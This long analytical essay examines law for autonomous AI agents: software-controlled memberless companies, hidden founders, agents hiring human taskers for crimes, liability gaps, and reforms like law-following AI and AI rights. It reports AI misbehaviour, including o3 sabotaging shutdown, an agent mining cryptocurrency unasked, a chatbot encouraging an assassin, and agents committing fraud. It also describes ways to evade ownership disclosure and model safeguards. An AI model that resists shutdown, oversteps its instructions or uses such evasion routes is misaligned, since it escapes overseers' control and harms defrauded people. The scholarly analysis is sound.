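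A founder can also avoid having a memberless company by setting up two LLCs, making each the only member of the other, and then withdrawing from both. Software then controls the pair. American corporation statutes stop companies from voting shares that they hold in themselves through a subsidiary, but LLC statutes typically contain no such rule. LoPucki thinks this arrangement is probably possible in all or nearly all American states.

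Another method keeps human members but makes them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, most of them strangers to one another, whose operating agreement requires 990 votes to approve any new decision. The founder pays 20 members to promise always to vote no. At most 980 can then vote yes, so the members cannot overrule the software. Four friends who favour the project could do the same more cheaply by requiring a unanimous vote and promising one another never to interfere.

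### Would a court accept it?

Bayern's main critic on how to read the statutes is Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. By Bayern's account, Scherer thinks the statutes presuppose members and that courts would find the result absurd. New York, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member would no longer be an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that a later section lets a company exist for a time with no members. He adds that the drafters of uniform acts have had a rule since 1953 against putting substantive provisions in definitions.

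Scherer also points out that New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which suggests that the legislature had humans in mind. This is a poor argument, since New York has allowed one company to manage another for decades, and legislatures often use such pronouns in provisions that plainly cover companies.

Bayern shows that Scherer is wrong to treat a company without members as something American law has never provided for. Virginia's statute allows an LLC to begin with no members and sets no default time limit. The uniform act also permits "shelf" companies, which somebody registers and keeps until a buyer wants one. But these examples don't prove that a court would recognise a company whose founder meant it to stay without members for ever. A shelf company is meant for a future owner, as Bayern acknowledges, so a judge could accept one and reject the other.

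The charge of absurdity is harder to answer from a statute's text, so Bayern asks how the issue would reach a court. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for 350,000 dollars. Eight months later, the house is worth 390,000 dollars and the neighbours discover who controls the owner. They may be unhappy, but it is unclear what legal wrong they have suffered. It is also unclear what a court should do for the seller, who has already been paid and would receive an unearned gain by getting the house back as well. Bayern concludes that courts would have little reason to undo such deals merely because of how a company governs itself.

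This works well for a robot that pays its bills. It works less well for the example agent, because buyers who lost their deposits were wronged and do have a claim. A judge who wanted to help them could look for a person who profited from the company, without needing to declare the company void. Bayern accepts that substantive abuse needs a separate debate. He also leaves open whether memberless companies would make fraud too difficult to police, given that fraud requires human intent. So he could be right about the statutes without having shown that the law is adequate for dealing with a dishonest agent.

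He cites no decision in which a court upheld a software-controlled company of this kind, and he expects answers only once such companies exist. But a founder would need only one favourable state, because under the internal affairs doctrine other states apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal governance. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, extends the idea of a software-controlled company to German, Swiss and British law.

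### Why LoPucki expects crime

*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) treats Bayern's technique as a serious danger. LoPucki defines an algorithmic entity as a company or other legal entity for which software makes the decisions without human participation. Someone who wrote the software but can no longer change it does not count as a controller. The example agent's founder has stopped supervising it, but if the founder kept a working password, they could take over again, and the company would not meet LoPucki's definition.

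LoPucki gives five reasons why somebody might create a company that no human controls: terrorism, a benefit to the founder or to someone the founder favours, a lasting effect on the world, curiosity, and avoiding liability. Software set up for the last reason would resemble the example agent. The founder tells the software to maximise its financial return, lets it choose the method, and hopes that prosecutors cannot prove intent if the method turns out to be criminal.

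LoPucki then argues that such companies would have their greatest advantage in crime. Part of his argument is that they have three advantages over businesses that humans control: they react faster, they do not lose knowledge when staff leave, and nobody can meaningfully hold them responsible. A human owner who uses the same software gets most of the speed and memory too. Only the freedom from punishment depends on having no human in control, and it most helps businesses that break the law.

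The company matters because it gives the software an identity. LoPucki imagines a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom. The program can collect bitcoin without a company, but it cannot lease a building, open a bank account or order goods from Amazon in its own name. It could invent a human identity, but that requires fraud, and sooner or later somebody may want to meet the person. A company can send a different employee to every meeting without arousing suspicion.

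The threat of punishment could still influence software that needs money to reach its goal, because a court can seize the company's bank balance. LoPucki himself thinks outsiders might deter the software from a particular method, though not from its goal.

### Four features of company law

LoPucki blames four features of the law, which reinforce one another:

- **Availability.** Software can lawfully have exclusive control of most types of entity in most countries.
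- **Mobility.** A company can move to another legal system quickly and cheaply, without moving its operations.
- **Anonymity.** Many governments, particularly in the United States, do not know who controls the companies they register.
- **Competition.** Governments earn money by selling company charters, so a strict one loses customers to a lenient one. In 2005 such sales brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue.

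LoPucki tested the first feature himself. Bayern had thought that a corporation, unlike an LLC, could never be autonomous, because its directors must be human. LoPucki registered a Delaware corporation, BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate said it would have no directors and would be managed by an LLC. Delaware accepted the certificate and later accepted an annual tax report for 2016 that named no director. In August 2017 the state's website still listed the company as in good standing.

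This shows that a registry will accept the paperwork, which is useful to an agent, but it doesn't settle what a court would decide. BA 230 also had a human involved, since LoPucki was filling in its forms. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* takes the opposite view of the law, that the managers of corporations must be natural persons, while other firms may have legal persons as managers. A founder who wanted to avoid the dispute would choose an LLC.

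The danger from mobility is partly a matter of numbers. LoPucki supposes that ten jurisdictions are each considering a ban on algorithmic entities, and that each has a 90% chance of adopting it. An entity with a copy in every jurisdiction can expect one copy to survive, since 10 × 0.1 = 1. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A treaty would change the result because it would replace ten separate decisions with something closer to a single decision. LoPucki doubts that governments would agree to such a treaty or keep to it, because of his fourth feature.

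His evidence on anonymity is the strongest. The researcher J.C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms in 181 countries that set up companies for clients. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity document at all. In an earlier experiment, Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation whose papers did not mention his name. The corporation then opened an online account at one of the five largest American banks, which asked him only for a scan of a driving licence with an old address on it. The customers in these experiments, including Sharman, were all human. The experiments show how the example agent's founder could hide, and the same method would work equally well if the company had an ordinary owner.

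### Would a human front do just as well?

Bayern defends memberless companies by arguing that software can already do nearly everything he describes if one willing person lends it a company, so allowing memberless companies adds little danger. LoPucki answers that almost any human collaborator would refuse to go beyond some point, that police can threaten them with prison, and that people are harder to copy than software. Someone who wants ten companies under ten separate people has to find and trust all ten.

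Both are partly right, because human fronts vary. A front who understands the scheme has a conscience and something to lose. LoPucki cites a World Bank-backed study in which investigators said that front men usually confess when the police come for them. Bayern concedes that a sole member who only lends a name can also rewrite the operating agreement and keep the profits.

But LoPucki also describes nominee directors, who sell their services and follow clients' instructions. The busiest have each held more than 4,000 directorships. A director of 4,000 companies is unlikely to examine any of them closely, and may never learn that the instructions come from software. LoPucki counts a company run this way as an algorithmic entity, as long as the human cannot control the software. This weakens his reply to Bayern, because a paid human director may be no obstacle to an agent.

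| Arrangement | Whom the buyers can sue | Weak point for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Company with no members | The company | A court may refuse to recognise it |
| Company with a paid nominee | The company, and perhaps the nominee | The nominee may quit or talk to the police |
| Company with an invented owner | The company | Investigators may find the lie |

In all three cases the company helps the buyers, because it gives them a named defendant to sue. If nobody answers the lawsuit, they can win by default, but they still have to collect the money. If the company's bank account holds only 800 of the 5,000 dollars they paid, they recover 16% of their money, before legal costs. If the agent has moved every deposit to its own wallet, they may recover nothing.

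If the founder had used a nominee's company instead of a memberless one, the buyers would be in much the same position. The lack of members therefore matters less in this fraud than the hidden founder and the unreachable money. It matters more if the founder dies or loses interest, because no nominee will keep working forever without a client who can sort out problems.

### Who has to report the owners?

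LoPucki considers four remedies. Governments would require safety features in software and check that developers had installed them. They would prohibit software from controlling companies. They would require every company to disclose its beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control it. And they would automate their cooperation with each other so that they could trace money across borders in real time. He doubts that governments will do all this before it is too late, and he thinks effective reform requires ending the competition to sell charters.

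He was too pessimistic about disclosure at first. He quoted an estimate that a bill before Congress in 2016 had a 1% chance of passing. Congress later passed the Corporate Transparency Act, and from 1 January 2024 many American companies had to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

The duty did not last long for domestic companies. An interim rule of 26 March 2025 exempted them, according to Weber and Issar's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers* (2026). A final rule, in force since 14 August 2026, made the exemption permanent. FinCEN will also delete the information it holds on Americans, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The Treasury describes the old duty as a burden on millions of law-abiding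 business owners and says that removing it does not compromise national security.

Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that only certain companies formed under foreign law and registered to do business in an American state or tribal jurisdiction must still report their beneficial owners, and even they need not report American owners. The example agent's founder can therefore avoid the federal ownership register by forming the company in the United States. Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) cautions that the exemption may not end the Act for domestic companies. The exemption is a regulation, and a later administration could replace it.

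This gap is only part of the problem. Under the international standard that LoPucki quotes, a beneficial owner is always a natural person. A memberless company that software controls may have no such person, so even an honest filing would not lead to a culprit. LoPucki argues that a duty to report would force the company either to admit that software controls it or to name a false owner, whom investigators could then question. That would work only if somebody checked the filings, and the bill that he examined in 2017 would have required neither copies of identity documents nor any verification by the states.

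A register can still help indirectly. The data that FinCEN is to delete includes details of "company applicants", the individuals who helped to register a company. For a memberless company, the applicant might be the only person the police could find. A founder who hired a service to act as the applicant would be harder to reach, but the service might have kept an email address or a payment record.

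### Laws about software-run businesses

Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reports that several states changed their business law to accommodate companies operated entirely through software. Vermont, for example, created a type of LLC that may use blockchain technology for some or all of its governance. The states made these changes while the federal government was deciding what to do about company owners.

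Wyoming lets an LLC register as a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that typically pools digital assets and makes decisions through a blockchain. In 2024 it also passed an act giving legal protection to members of certain nonprofit DAOs. *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes how Brooklyn Law School's clinic has explored whether an AI could be a DAO's managing member or hold a membership interest. The Wyoming statutes support Bayern's claim that legislatures have become more willing to let software govern a business. They do not show that a legislature has approved a company that no human controls, and a DAO ordinarily has human members who vote.

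Other states have moved the opposite way. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* discusses laws in Idaho and Utah against AI personhood. A law that only bars an AI from being a legal person would not block Bayern's technique, because the legal person is the company and the software is its property. To block the technique, a legislature would have to require every company to have a human member, and apply that requirement through any chain of companies that own one another. The company with 1,000 powerless members would still meet that requirement.

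## Who is guilty when an agent hires people to commit a crime?

Defrauded buyers can sue a company, but only a human being can go to prison for the fraud, and usually only one with *mens rea*. An agent that hires people can make such a human harder to find by dividing the crime into jobs that each look harmless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines this problem, mainly under English law. It compares the agent to the planner in a heist film, who recruits specialists and tells each only what they need to know. The agent's specialists are "taskers", people who take single jobs online, and some may not know they are helping with a crime.

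### How an agent hires people

To hire someone, an agent needs a user's credit card details or login for a freelance site such as Fiverr or Upwork. It can then fill in forms, write to taskers and pay them. Krook argues that even fairly simple agents can commit physical crimes this way, because a tasker can drive, carry things and talk to people face to face.

His main evidence is RentAHuman, a platform where agents themselves can post jobs for humans. The jobs have included taking a photograph, tasting food, attending a meeting and surveying the quality of a high school in Haiti. One agent advertised for someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club at 19:30 on 13 February 2026 and hand him a cold Pepsi.

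Krook doubts the platform because it relies on cryptocurrencies and discloses little about its operation or funding. Some users call it a scam, and some seem to be there for the jokes. He treats it as a prototype. Its advertisements show that an agent can offer work, but they are weaker evidence that strangers will reliably turn up and do it, and none of the jobs he lists is criminal. "Seen in use" is therefore a fair grade for posting jobs, but hiring people for a crime is still an extrapolation.

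### Accessories and innocent agents

In English law, someone who helps or encourages another person to commit a crime is an accessory. The prosecutor has to prove that the accessory gave help or encouragement, meant to give it, and knew the facts that made the act criminal. A court can then convict the accessory as if they had committed the act themselves, even if it does not convict the person who did.

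A few words of encouragement can be enough to make someone guilty of a crime that another person commits. Krook cites *R v Giannetto* (1997), in which the Court of Appeal gave the example of a husband who replies "oh goody" on hearing that someone intends to kill his wife.

The innocent agent principle applies when the person who performs the act doesn't know what they are doing. ("Agent" here means a human whom someone else uses as an instrument.) In the old case of *Saunders & Archer*, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of the child's murder but did not convict his wife.

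So a tasker who knows nothing about the crime is innocent, and whoever knowingly used them is guilty. But if software did the planning, then software used the tasker, and software cannot be guilty. One answer is to treat the software as another innocent agent and look for the person who used it. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) describes a model of this kind by the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, who compares the program to a child or an animal that someone uses to commit an offence. This works as long as the person using the software intended the crime.

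The closest real case Krook cites is *R v Chail* (2023). Jaswant Singh Chail, a young man with a mental illness, told an AI companion he had created in the app Replika that he was an assassin and that his purpose was to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied that it was impressed and that this was "very wise". According to Krook, the judge found this encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Krook thinks a human who sent the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

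The Chail case is good evidence that software can produce words that would count as encouragement if a person had written them, and that such words can influence a vulnerable man. But it does little to show that software can recruit criminals, because Chail brought the plan to the chatbot, and the chatbot did not hire anyone or organise anything. The judge reached no conclusion about whether the chatbot was culpable and did not focus on Replika's liability. The case left no responsibility gap, because Chail himself had the intent.

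### An agent that goes too far

In the first of Krook's three main scenarios, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people on Fiverr to establish a company, arrange the finances and organise meetings. Within weeks, the scheme has regular meetings and a fringe religion that the agent invented to inspire followers. The user is shocked when they come back to the agent.

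The user gave the instruction but never intended a crime, so Krook finds the user not liable. The taskers performed the physical acts, and their guilt depends on what they knew. A tasker who only filed the company's papers may have known nothing, but one who ran the weekly meetings would probably have found out where the money came from. The developer wrote the software without intending or foreseeing the scheme. The agent planned everything, but the law does not recognize it as a person or as having a mind. If none of the taskers knew about the scheme, no one is guilty of the crime that was committed.

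Krook's scenario closely fits the example agent, whose founder also asked only for money. But Krook is too quick to excuse the user. His story stops when the user discovers the scheme, and a user who then left the agent running and kept the income could no longer claim ignorance. The user might even have been reckless from the start, if they knew that agents sometimes break the law to reach a goal. Krook cites an Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency during its training without being asked. As such incidents become better known, users will find it harder to claim that nobody could have expected an agent to break the law.

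### A user nobody can find

In the second scenario, the user hides behind a shell company or a proxy, or runs a freely available model that needs no account. The agent then organises a crime. Without the chat records, nobody can tell whether the user ordered it or the agent went beyond its instructions.

Krook again marks the user as not liable, this time because the police cannot find them. A user who ordered the crime is guilty under existing law, so a new offence would not help, but a way of tracing agents to their users might.

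A case against the developer is also difficult. The prosecutor would have to show that the agent had malfunctioned, but it might have been obeying its user. The user might also have jailbroken it, or tricked it into ignoring its safety limits. As in the first scenario, the agent itself cannot be guilty.

The taskers' guilt still depends on their knowledge, but their practical position is worse because they are the only people the police can identify. Krook expects the authorities to have a strong incentive to hold them responsible. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a comparable case. After a fatal accident involving an Uber self-driving test vehicle in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and charged the human safety driver instead. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. However, her job was to watch the road, while a tasker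 who delivers a parcel has no similar duty to watch the agent.

Taskers can also be useful witnesses. An agent might tell a tasker that its user had asked for one thing but that it had decided to do another. That message could be the only surviving evidence of what the user wanted.

### A team of agents

In the third scenario, a user tells a team of agents to commit a crime. Those agents bring in more agents, which hire the taskers. Krook compares the result to a terrorist organisation whose cells know little about each other. In a bank robbery, one tasker might rent a van, another might drive it to an address, and a third might teach somebody to pick locks.

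The user who ordered the robbery had the *mens rea*, and a long chain of intermediaries is no defence, though it may make the order harder to prove. Guilt is harder to assign when the agents commit some other crime. Krook says the user is not liable for an unrelated crime they neither intended nor foresaw, and he thinks interactions among many agents make such crimes more likely.

Most of the taskers would be innocent because they would know only about their own jobs. There may be several developers, since one team could combine agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and each company could argue that it could not have foreseen what the others' agents would do. The agents would not have a guilty mind, either individually or together.

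Krook also considers a single criminal user and a group of users, which makes five scenarios with four parties in each. Of the 20 results, he counts one in which a party is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. He concludes that there is a clear responsibility gap.

This count overstates the gap. The agent itself accounts for five of the nine, and it is never liable. A crime with one guilty party and three innocent ones also leaves no gap, just as there is none when a bank robber rents a van from an innocent firm. There is a gap only if every tasker was ignorant, no developer was at fault, and the user either did not intend the crime or cannot be found.

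### Testing the remedies on a courier

Krook proposes strict liability for users and taskers when a risk is common knowledge, and an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI model's safeguards. For developers, he proposes strict liability for risks to society as a whole and a form of corporate liability from Australian law. This form of liability lets a court infer a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices, so the prosecutor doesn't have to find one employee who intended the harm. He also thinks courts may come to impose a duty of care on taskers who deal with AI agents.

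Suppose the example agent starts selling stolen phones. It pays a courier 30 pounds to collect a sealed box from a storage unit and hand it to a buyer. Neither the courier nor the agent's founder knows that the phones are stolen, and the offence requires that knowledge. The courier is innocent under present law because, as Krook explains, an accessory must know at least "the essential matters" of the offence. Krook's proposals would change this result.

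| Proposal | Whom it could reach | Difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for commonly known risks | The courier and the founder | The courier could not have discovered the theft, and nobody can find the founder |
| Duty of care for taskers | The courier, if something looked wrong | An ordinary job gives no warning |
| Offence of bypassing safeguards | Nobody | The founder asked for money and bypassed nothing |
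| Strict liability for developers | Nobody | A box of phones is no threat to society as a whole |
| Corporate liability for developers | Perhaps the developer | Somebody must show that its practices were reckless and led to this crime |

Strict liability is harshest on the courier. If it became common knowledge that agents sell stolen goods, a courier who delivered them would be guilty even if the most careful courier might have done the same. Couriers could protect themselves by refusing to work for agents, unless the agent posed as a human customer. Refusing would make crimes harder to organise but would also stop honest deliveries.

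The duty of care distinguishes better between couriers. Suppose the agent offers 600 pounds for a collection at three in the morning and tells the courier not to ask what is in the box. Krook thinks such deliberate ignorance might already supply the *mens rea*. The new duty would therefore matter most for a courier who was careless but did not deliberately avoid the truth. Breaking a duty of care usually leads to compensation, so the owner of the phones could sue the courier, who may have little money.

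Strict liability for the founder is easier to defend, because the founder chose to release the agent and expected to profit from it. Krook suggests a law modelled on the Animals Act 1971, which governs the liability of people who keep dangerous animals. He concedes that foreseeability would probably still matter, since a user may have no reason to think an agent dangerous if it has never misbehaved. Much would depend on whether lawmakers treated profit-seeking agents like tigers, which are considered dangerous as a class, or like dogs, for which the individual animal's history of biting matters. Under either approach, the founder would have to be identified.

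The offence of bypassing safeguards is aimed at people such as someone who jailbreaks a commercial model to plan a robbery, though that person is already guilty of the robbery. Krook admits that the offence might also burden people who jailbreak models for research.

Developers also have a defence. Under the *Bolam* rule, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts, provided the practice stands up to logical scrutiny. A developer that tested its model as carefully as its competitors did might therefore escape a negligence claim.

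So as long as the founder stays hidden, these proposals would be more likely to punish the courier than anyone else, even though the courier knew the least. If the police could identify the founder, strict liability could shift the burden to someone who had a real choice about releasing the agent.

### Deterrence without guilt

In *‘Hard AI Crime’*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) define a hard AI crime as an intentional act by an AI agent that would be a crime if a human did it, and for which no human is criminally responsible. The agent makes its decisions without human involvement, and the people behind it neither intended the crime nor could reasonably have foreseen it. Nerantzi and Sartor would not look for a culprit in a case like this.

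Their main example is spoofing, in which a trader places large orders intending to cancel them before they go through. Placing and cancelling orders is otherwise legal, so the crime depends on the trader's intention. By their account, Navinder Sarao set off the "flash crash" of 2010 by spoofing, causing losses of about a trillion dollars within 20 minutes. His software followed his instructions, so he was an ordinary criminal. If someone had instead told a program to maximise profits and it had learned to spoof by itself, that would have been a hard AI crime.

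Krook says that software has no mind and so no intent. Nerantzi and Sartor think that some trading programs can have intent in criminal law's technical sense, which covers the means that someone knowingly chooses as well as the final aim. But they deny that such a program is culpable, because it can respond to reasons of self-interest but not to moral ones. Small children are likewise not culpable, even when they act on purpose. On either view, a court cannot convict the program.

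Nerantzi and Sartor conclude that criminal law has not failed. A harm for which nobody is culpable may be a tragedy or a reason to pay compensation, but it isn't a crime, and no guilty party has escaped. They think the legal system lacks a way to deter the agent, so they propose a separate set of sanctions based on the economic theory of crime. The economist Gary Becker developed this theory in the 1960s, and it assumes that an offender compares the expected gain with the expected penalty. Critics object that people are less rational than that, and that using punishment purely to manipulate them disregards their moral rights. Nerantzi and Sartor answer that neither objection applies to the agent, because it is a program designed to maximise something and has no moral rights.

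Like the fine for the deposit fraud, such a sanction deters only an offender that takes the penalty into account. Nerantzi and Sartor have in mind an agent with a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes. The example agent instead runs on a language model and is instructed to make money, and only experiments could show whether the threat of a fine would reliably change its behavior.

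Someone also has to build the deterrent into the agent. *AI Crime*, a project description from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, suggests that only people who leave such a mechanism out of their agents, or who delegate to them carelessly, are eligible for punishment. Prosecutors would again have a human defendant, but the example agent's founder has strong reasons to leave the mechanism out and is already in hiding.

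Krook also objects that if the authorities ban one copy of an agent, its user can start another, while banning the whole model penalises everyone who was using it lawfully. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* finds a coherent theoretical case for punishing AI, partly because doing so might deter others, but rejects the idea as too costly and too radical a legal change. It prefers modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to persons, perhaps with wider civil liability.

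### Finding human fault in the records

Mukherjee and Chang are more optimistic about existing law. They think that an agent's independence hides the fault of the people behind it, and that courts could uncover this fault with better evidence. Under their method, Operational Agency, a court would treat the goal that people built into the system or gave it as evidence of their intent, the risks that the system could predict as evidence of what they should have foreseen, and the system's safety limits as evidence of how much care they took.

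In Mukherjee and Chang's main hypothetical, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot starts several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang would place most of the responsibility on the developer if it had rewarded the speed of data collection above legality, its own tests had shown the system choosing to infringe copyright, and the logs contained warnings that the system was designed to override. They would then place little on the user, whose request was innocent. The user would bear much more of it if they had told CreatorBot to get round the access restrictions on a competitor's website.

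The same method might help with the stolen phones. The agent's records could show that it had compared the price with the usual price and rated the phones as probably stolen. They could also show exactly what the founder had asked for. But the agent runs on a rented server, so the developer of its model doesn't have these records, and the police would have to find the server before someone erased it.

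Even complete records might not support a conviction. Mukherjee and Chang say that a goal like maximising user engagement "at all costs" might point to recklessness or negligence more than to a specific intent to do harm. The founder's instruction to make as much money as possible is similar, so it might not be enough to convict, because the offence in this example requires knowledge. Mukherjee and Chang also call an AI system the "quintessential" innocent agent, but the innocent agent principle applies only to a person who deliberately used the agent to bring about the crime.

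Their five case studies do not test this point. All five were civil disputes with known companies or public bodies, over a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, tenant screening, hiring software, police use of a gunshot detector, and software that landlords used to set rents. The method may well work in such disputes and still be of little use against an anonymous founder.

Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge two limits to their method. If a harm was unforeseeable and the system's safety limits were reasonable, nobody is at fault under their method. When thousands of agents belonging to different people influence one another on a shared platform, it may be impossible to trace a harm to any one person's choices.

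### Is there a gap?

Much of the disagreement comes from what each author thinks the law is missing. Krook thinks it lacks liability and wants new offences to create it. Nerantzi and Sartor want to leave the rules of guilt alone because they think the problem is a lack of deterrence, while Mukherjee and Chang think it is mainly a lack of evidence.

They also differ about how much a person has to foresee. In *Crimes without criminals* (2025), Nerantzi and Sartor say the gap covers harmful acts that no human planned or could have foreseen. If a person has to be able to foresee the particular crime, the gap is wide, because the founder had no reason to expect stolen phones. If it is enough to foresee that an agent told only to make money might commit some crime, the gap is much narrower.

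Some legal scholars defend the broader reading under the name "foreseeable unforeseeability". They argue that releasing an unpredictable agent is itself the fault, because otherwise its unpredictability would shield whoever released it. Nerantzi and Sartor doubt that this argument is enough. They say an abstract possibility of harm can justify making someone pay compensation, but it does not give that person a guilty mind. A society might also decide that the benefits of such agents are worth the risk.

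Suppose, finally, that the police have identified the founder. If the founder read a warning in the agent's logs that the phones were probably stolen and let the sale go ahead, a human has a guilty mind, and none of these authors would see a gap. They would disagree if the founder never opened the logs. Mukherjee and Chang hold developers responsible for knowing what their systems recorded, and if that rule were extended to the founder, the unread warning would count against them. Nerantzi and Sartor would ask whether the founder could reasonably have foreseen a crime of this kind. Krook's strict liability would apply without proof that the founder knew about the crime or could have foreseen it, as long as the risk was common knowledge.

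## Which proposed legal reforms survive the test?

Krook's strict liability could be enforced against the example agent's founder only after the police had found them. Four other proposals might do more, because they regulate how developers design agents, who owns the agents, what agents can gain from honest trade, and how long agents may act without human approval. Two of the four concern catastrophes far larger than a 5,000-dollar fraud, but testing them all against the example agent can still show whose cooperation each one needs.

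### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, about as broad as those it imposes on people, and should require developers to design agents that rigorously comply. A law-following agent is loyal to its user within the law and refuses illegal orders. The paper calls an agent whose loyalty lacks that limit an "AI henchman".

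This would change the form of the law, which has so far commanded human beings. It regulates even companies through the people who act for them. But the idea of building rules into software is old. Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code, and doubted that code could capture rules that need interpretation. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that current AI models can read and reason about statutes in ordinary language with some reliability. They expect future agents to look up changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases.

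The strongest example is government, where the threat of liability deters little because immunity doctrines often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. Human officials may refuse unlawful orders, but that safeguard would be lost if AI henchmen replaced them.

The proposal does well against the example agent if its founder uses a law-following model. Even if the founder told it only to make as much money as possible, the agent would recognise that taking deposits for goods it doesn't have is fraud, and it would look for another way to make money. Nobody would need to identify the founder, because the fraud would not happen. The stolen phones are a harder case, because an agent that had rated them as probably stolen should refuse to sell them, but one that had no reason for suspicion would go ahead.

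A hostile founder can get around these safeguards by choosing a model that wasn't trained to obey the law, or by retraining an open-weight model until it stops refusing. A founder who only wants profit may also prefer the model that refuses least often.

O'Keefe and colleagues present their proposal as a complement to human liability, and they argue for it most strongly in high-stakes uses such as government. It suits government because a public authority can decline to buy an agent that fails a compliance test, wherever its developer is. It doesn't help the buyers who lost their deposits, because they never chose the agent.

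### A human owner for every agent

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a hypothetical crime. In 2030, a householder lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service that runs on GPT-7, sends out some cheap Qwen agents and coordinates with Alexa. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the Claude agent that approved the connection. It is hard to say how many AI agents were involved, let alone which one was at fault.

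Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects each act of an AI system to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identification sorts the software into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that misbehaved. They think the law needs both, because an owner who took every reasonable precaution may still be unable to predict or prevent what an agent does.

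Arbel and colleagues explain thick identification with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever Betty does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. But if each twin is content as long as either of them prospers, the law has to punish both, or one will take the blame while the other keeps the money. Twenty copies of the example agent could resemble either pair of twins. They cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the researchers told them no other copy existed. This suggests that some models treat a copy's survival as partly their own, although a shutdown experiment is only indirect evidence of how they would respond to fines.

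The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It would be a legal person, like a company, but run by AI systems. Unlike LoPucki's algorithmic entities, it would need identifiable human owners who disclose their ownership. The law would treat an act as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on narrow permissions, such as permission to spend up to $50 on advertising.

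The certificate deals with thin identification. For thick identification, Arbel and colleagues rely on self-interest. Every agent needs money and computing power, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager that handed control to software with different goals could lose everything, so it would have a reason to check carefully. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money, and the survivors would eventually behave like single agents with stable goals. They would avoid paying damages because damages use up resources.

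The weak point is the reliance on long-run incentives. A deposit fraud takes a few weeks, and bankruptcy doesn't deter a founder who plans to abandon the A-corp afterwards. The buyers' best protection would therefore be the named human owner, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

A worst-case agent would avoid the system by not registering. It can use a cryptocurrency wallet without a certificate, and it would lose little if courts refused to recognise its sales, because it never intends to sue anyone. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough. To LoPucki's fear that software-run companies would escape to lenient countries, they reply that governments could impose requirements at chokepoints such as access to American markets and to computing power. A server company would then ask for a certificate before renting to an agent, and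 a marketplace would ask for one before listing the agent's goods.

This is a substantial reply, because such checks would obstruct the example agent even if nobody found its founder. But the agent could pose as a human customer. To stop that, server companies would have to identify all their customers, and LoPucki's evidence on firms that set up companies suggests that many would do this badly. The founder could also pay a nominee to be the registered owner. And now that the United States has cut back ownership reporting, it may be hard to win support for a law that requires more disclosure from software-run companies.

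### Could contracts make peace more attractive than war?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider a far more powerful opponent than the example agent. They imagine AI systems that have roughly human abilities and are "misaligned", meaning they pursue goals people do not want. They propose giving such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. The aim is to make people safer, and they use game theory to show how these rights could do so. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious.

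The model has two players, humans and AIs, and each can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacking includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them when humans do it, and means permanently preventing humans from pursuing their own goals when AIs do it. The payoffs under present law are as follows, with the humans' payoff first.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
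| **Humans leave AIs alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AIs hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for the AIs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone.

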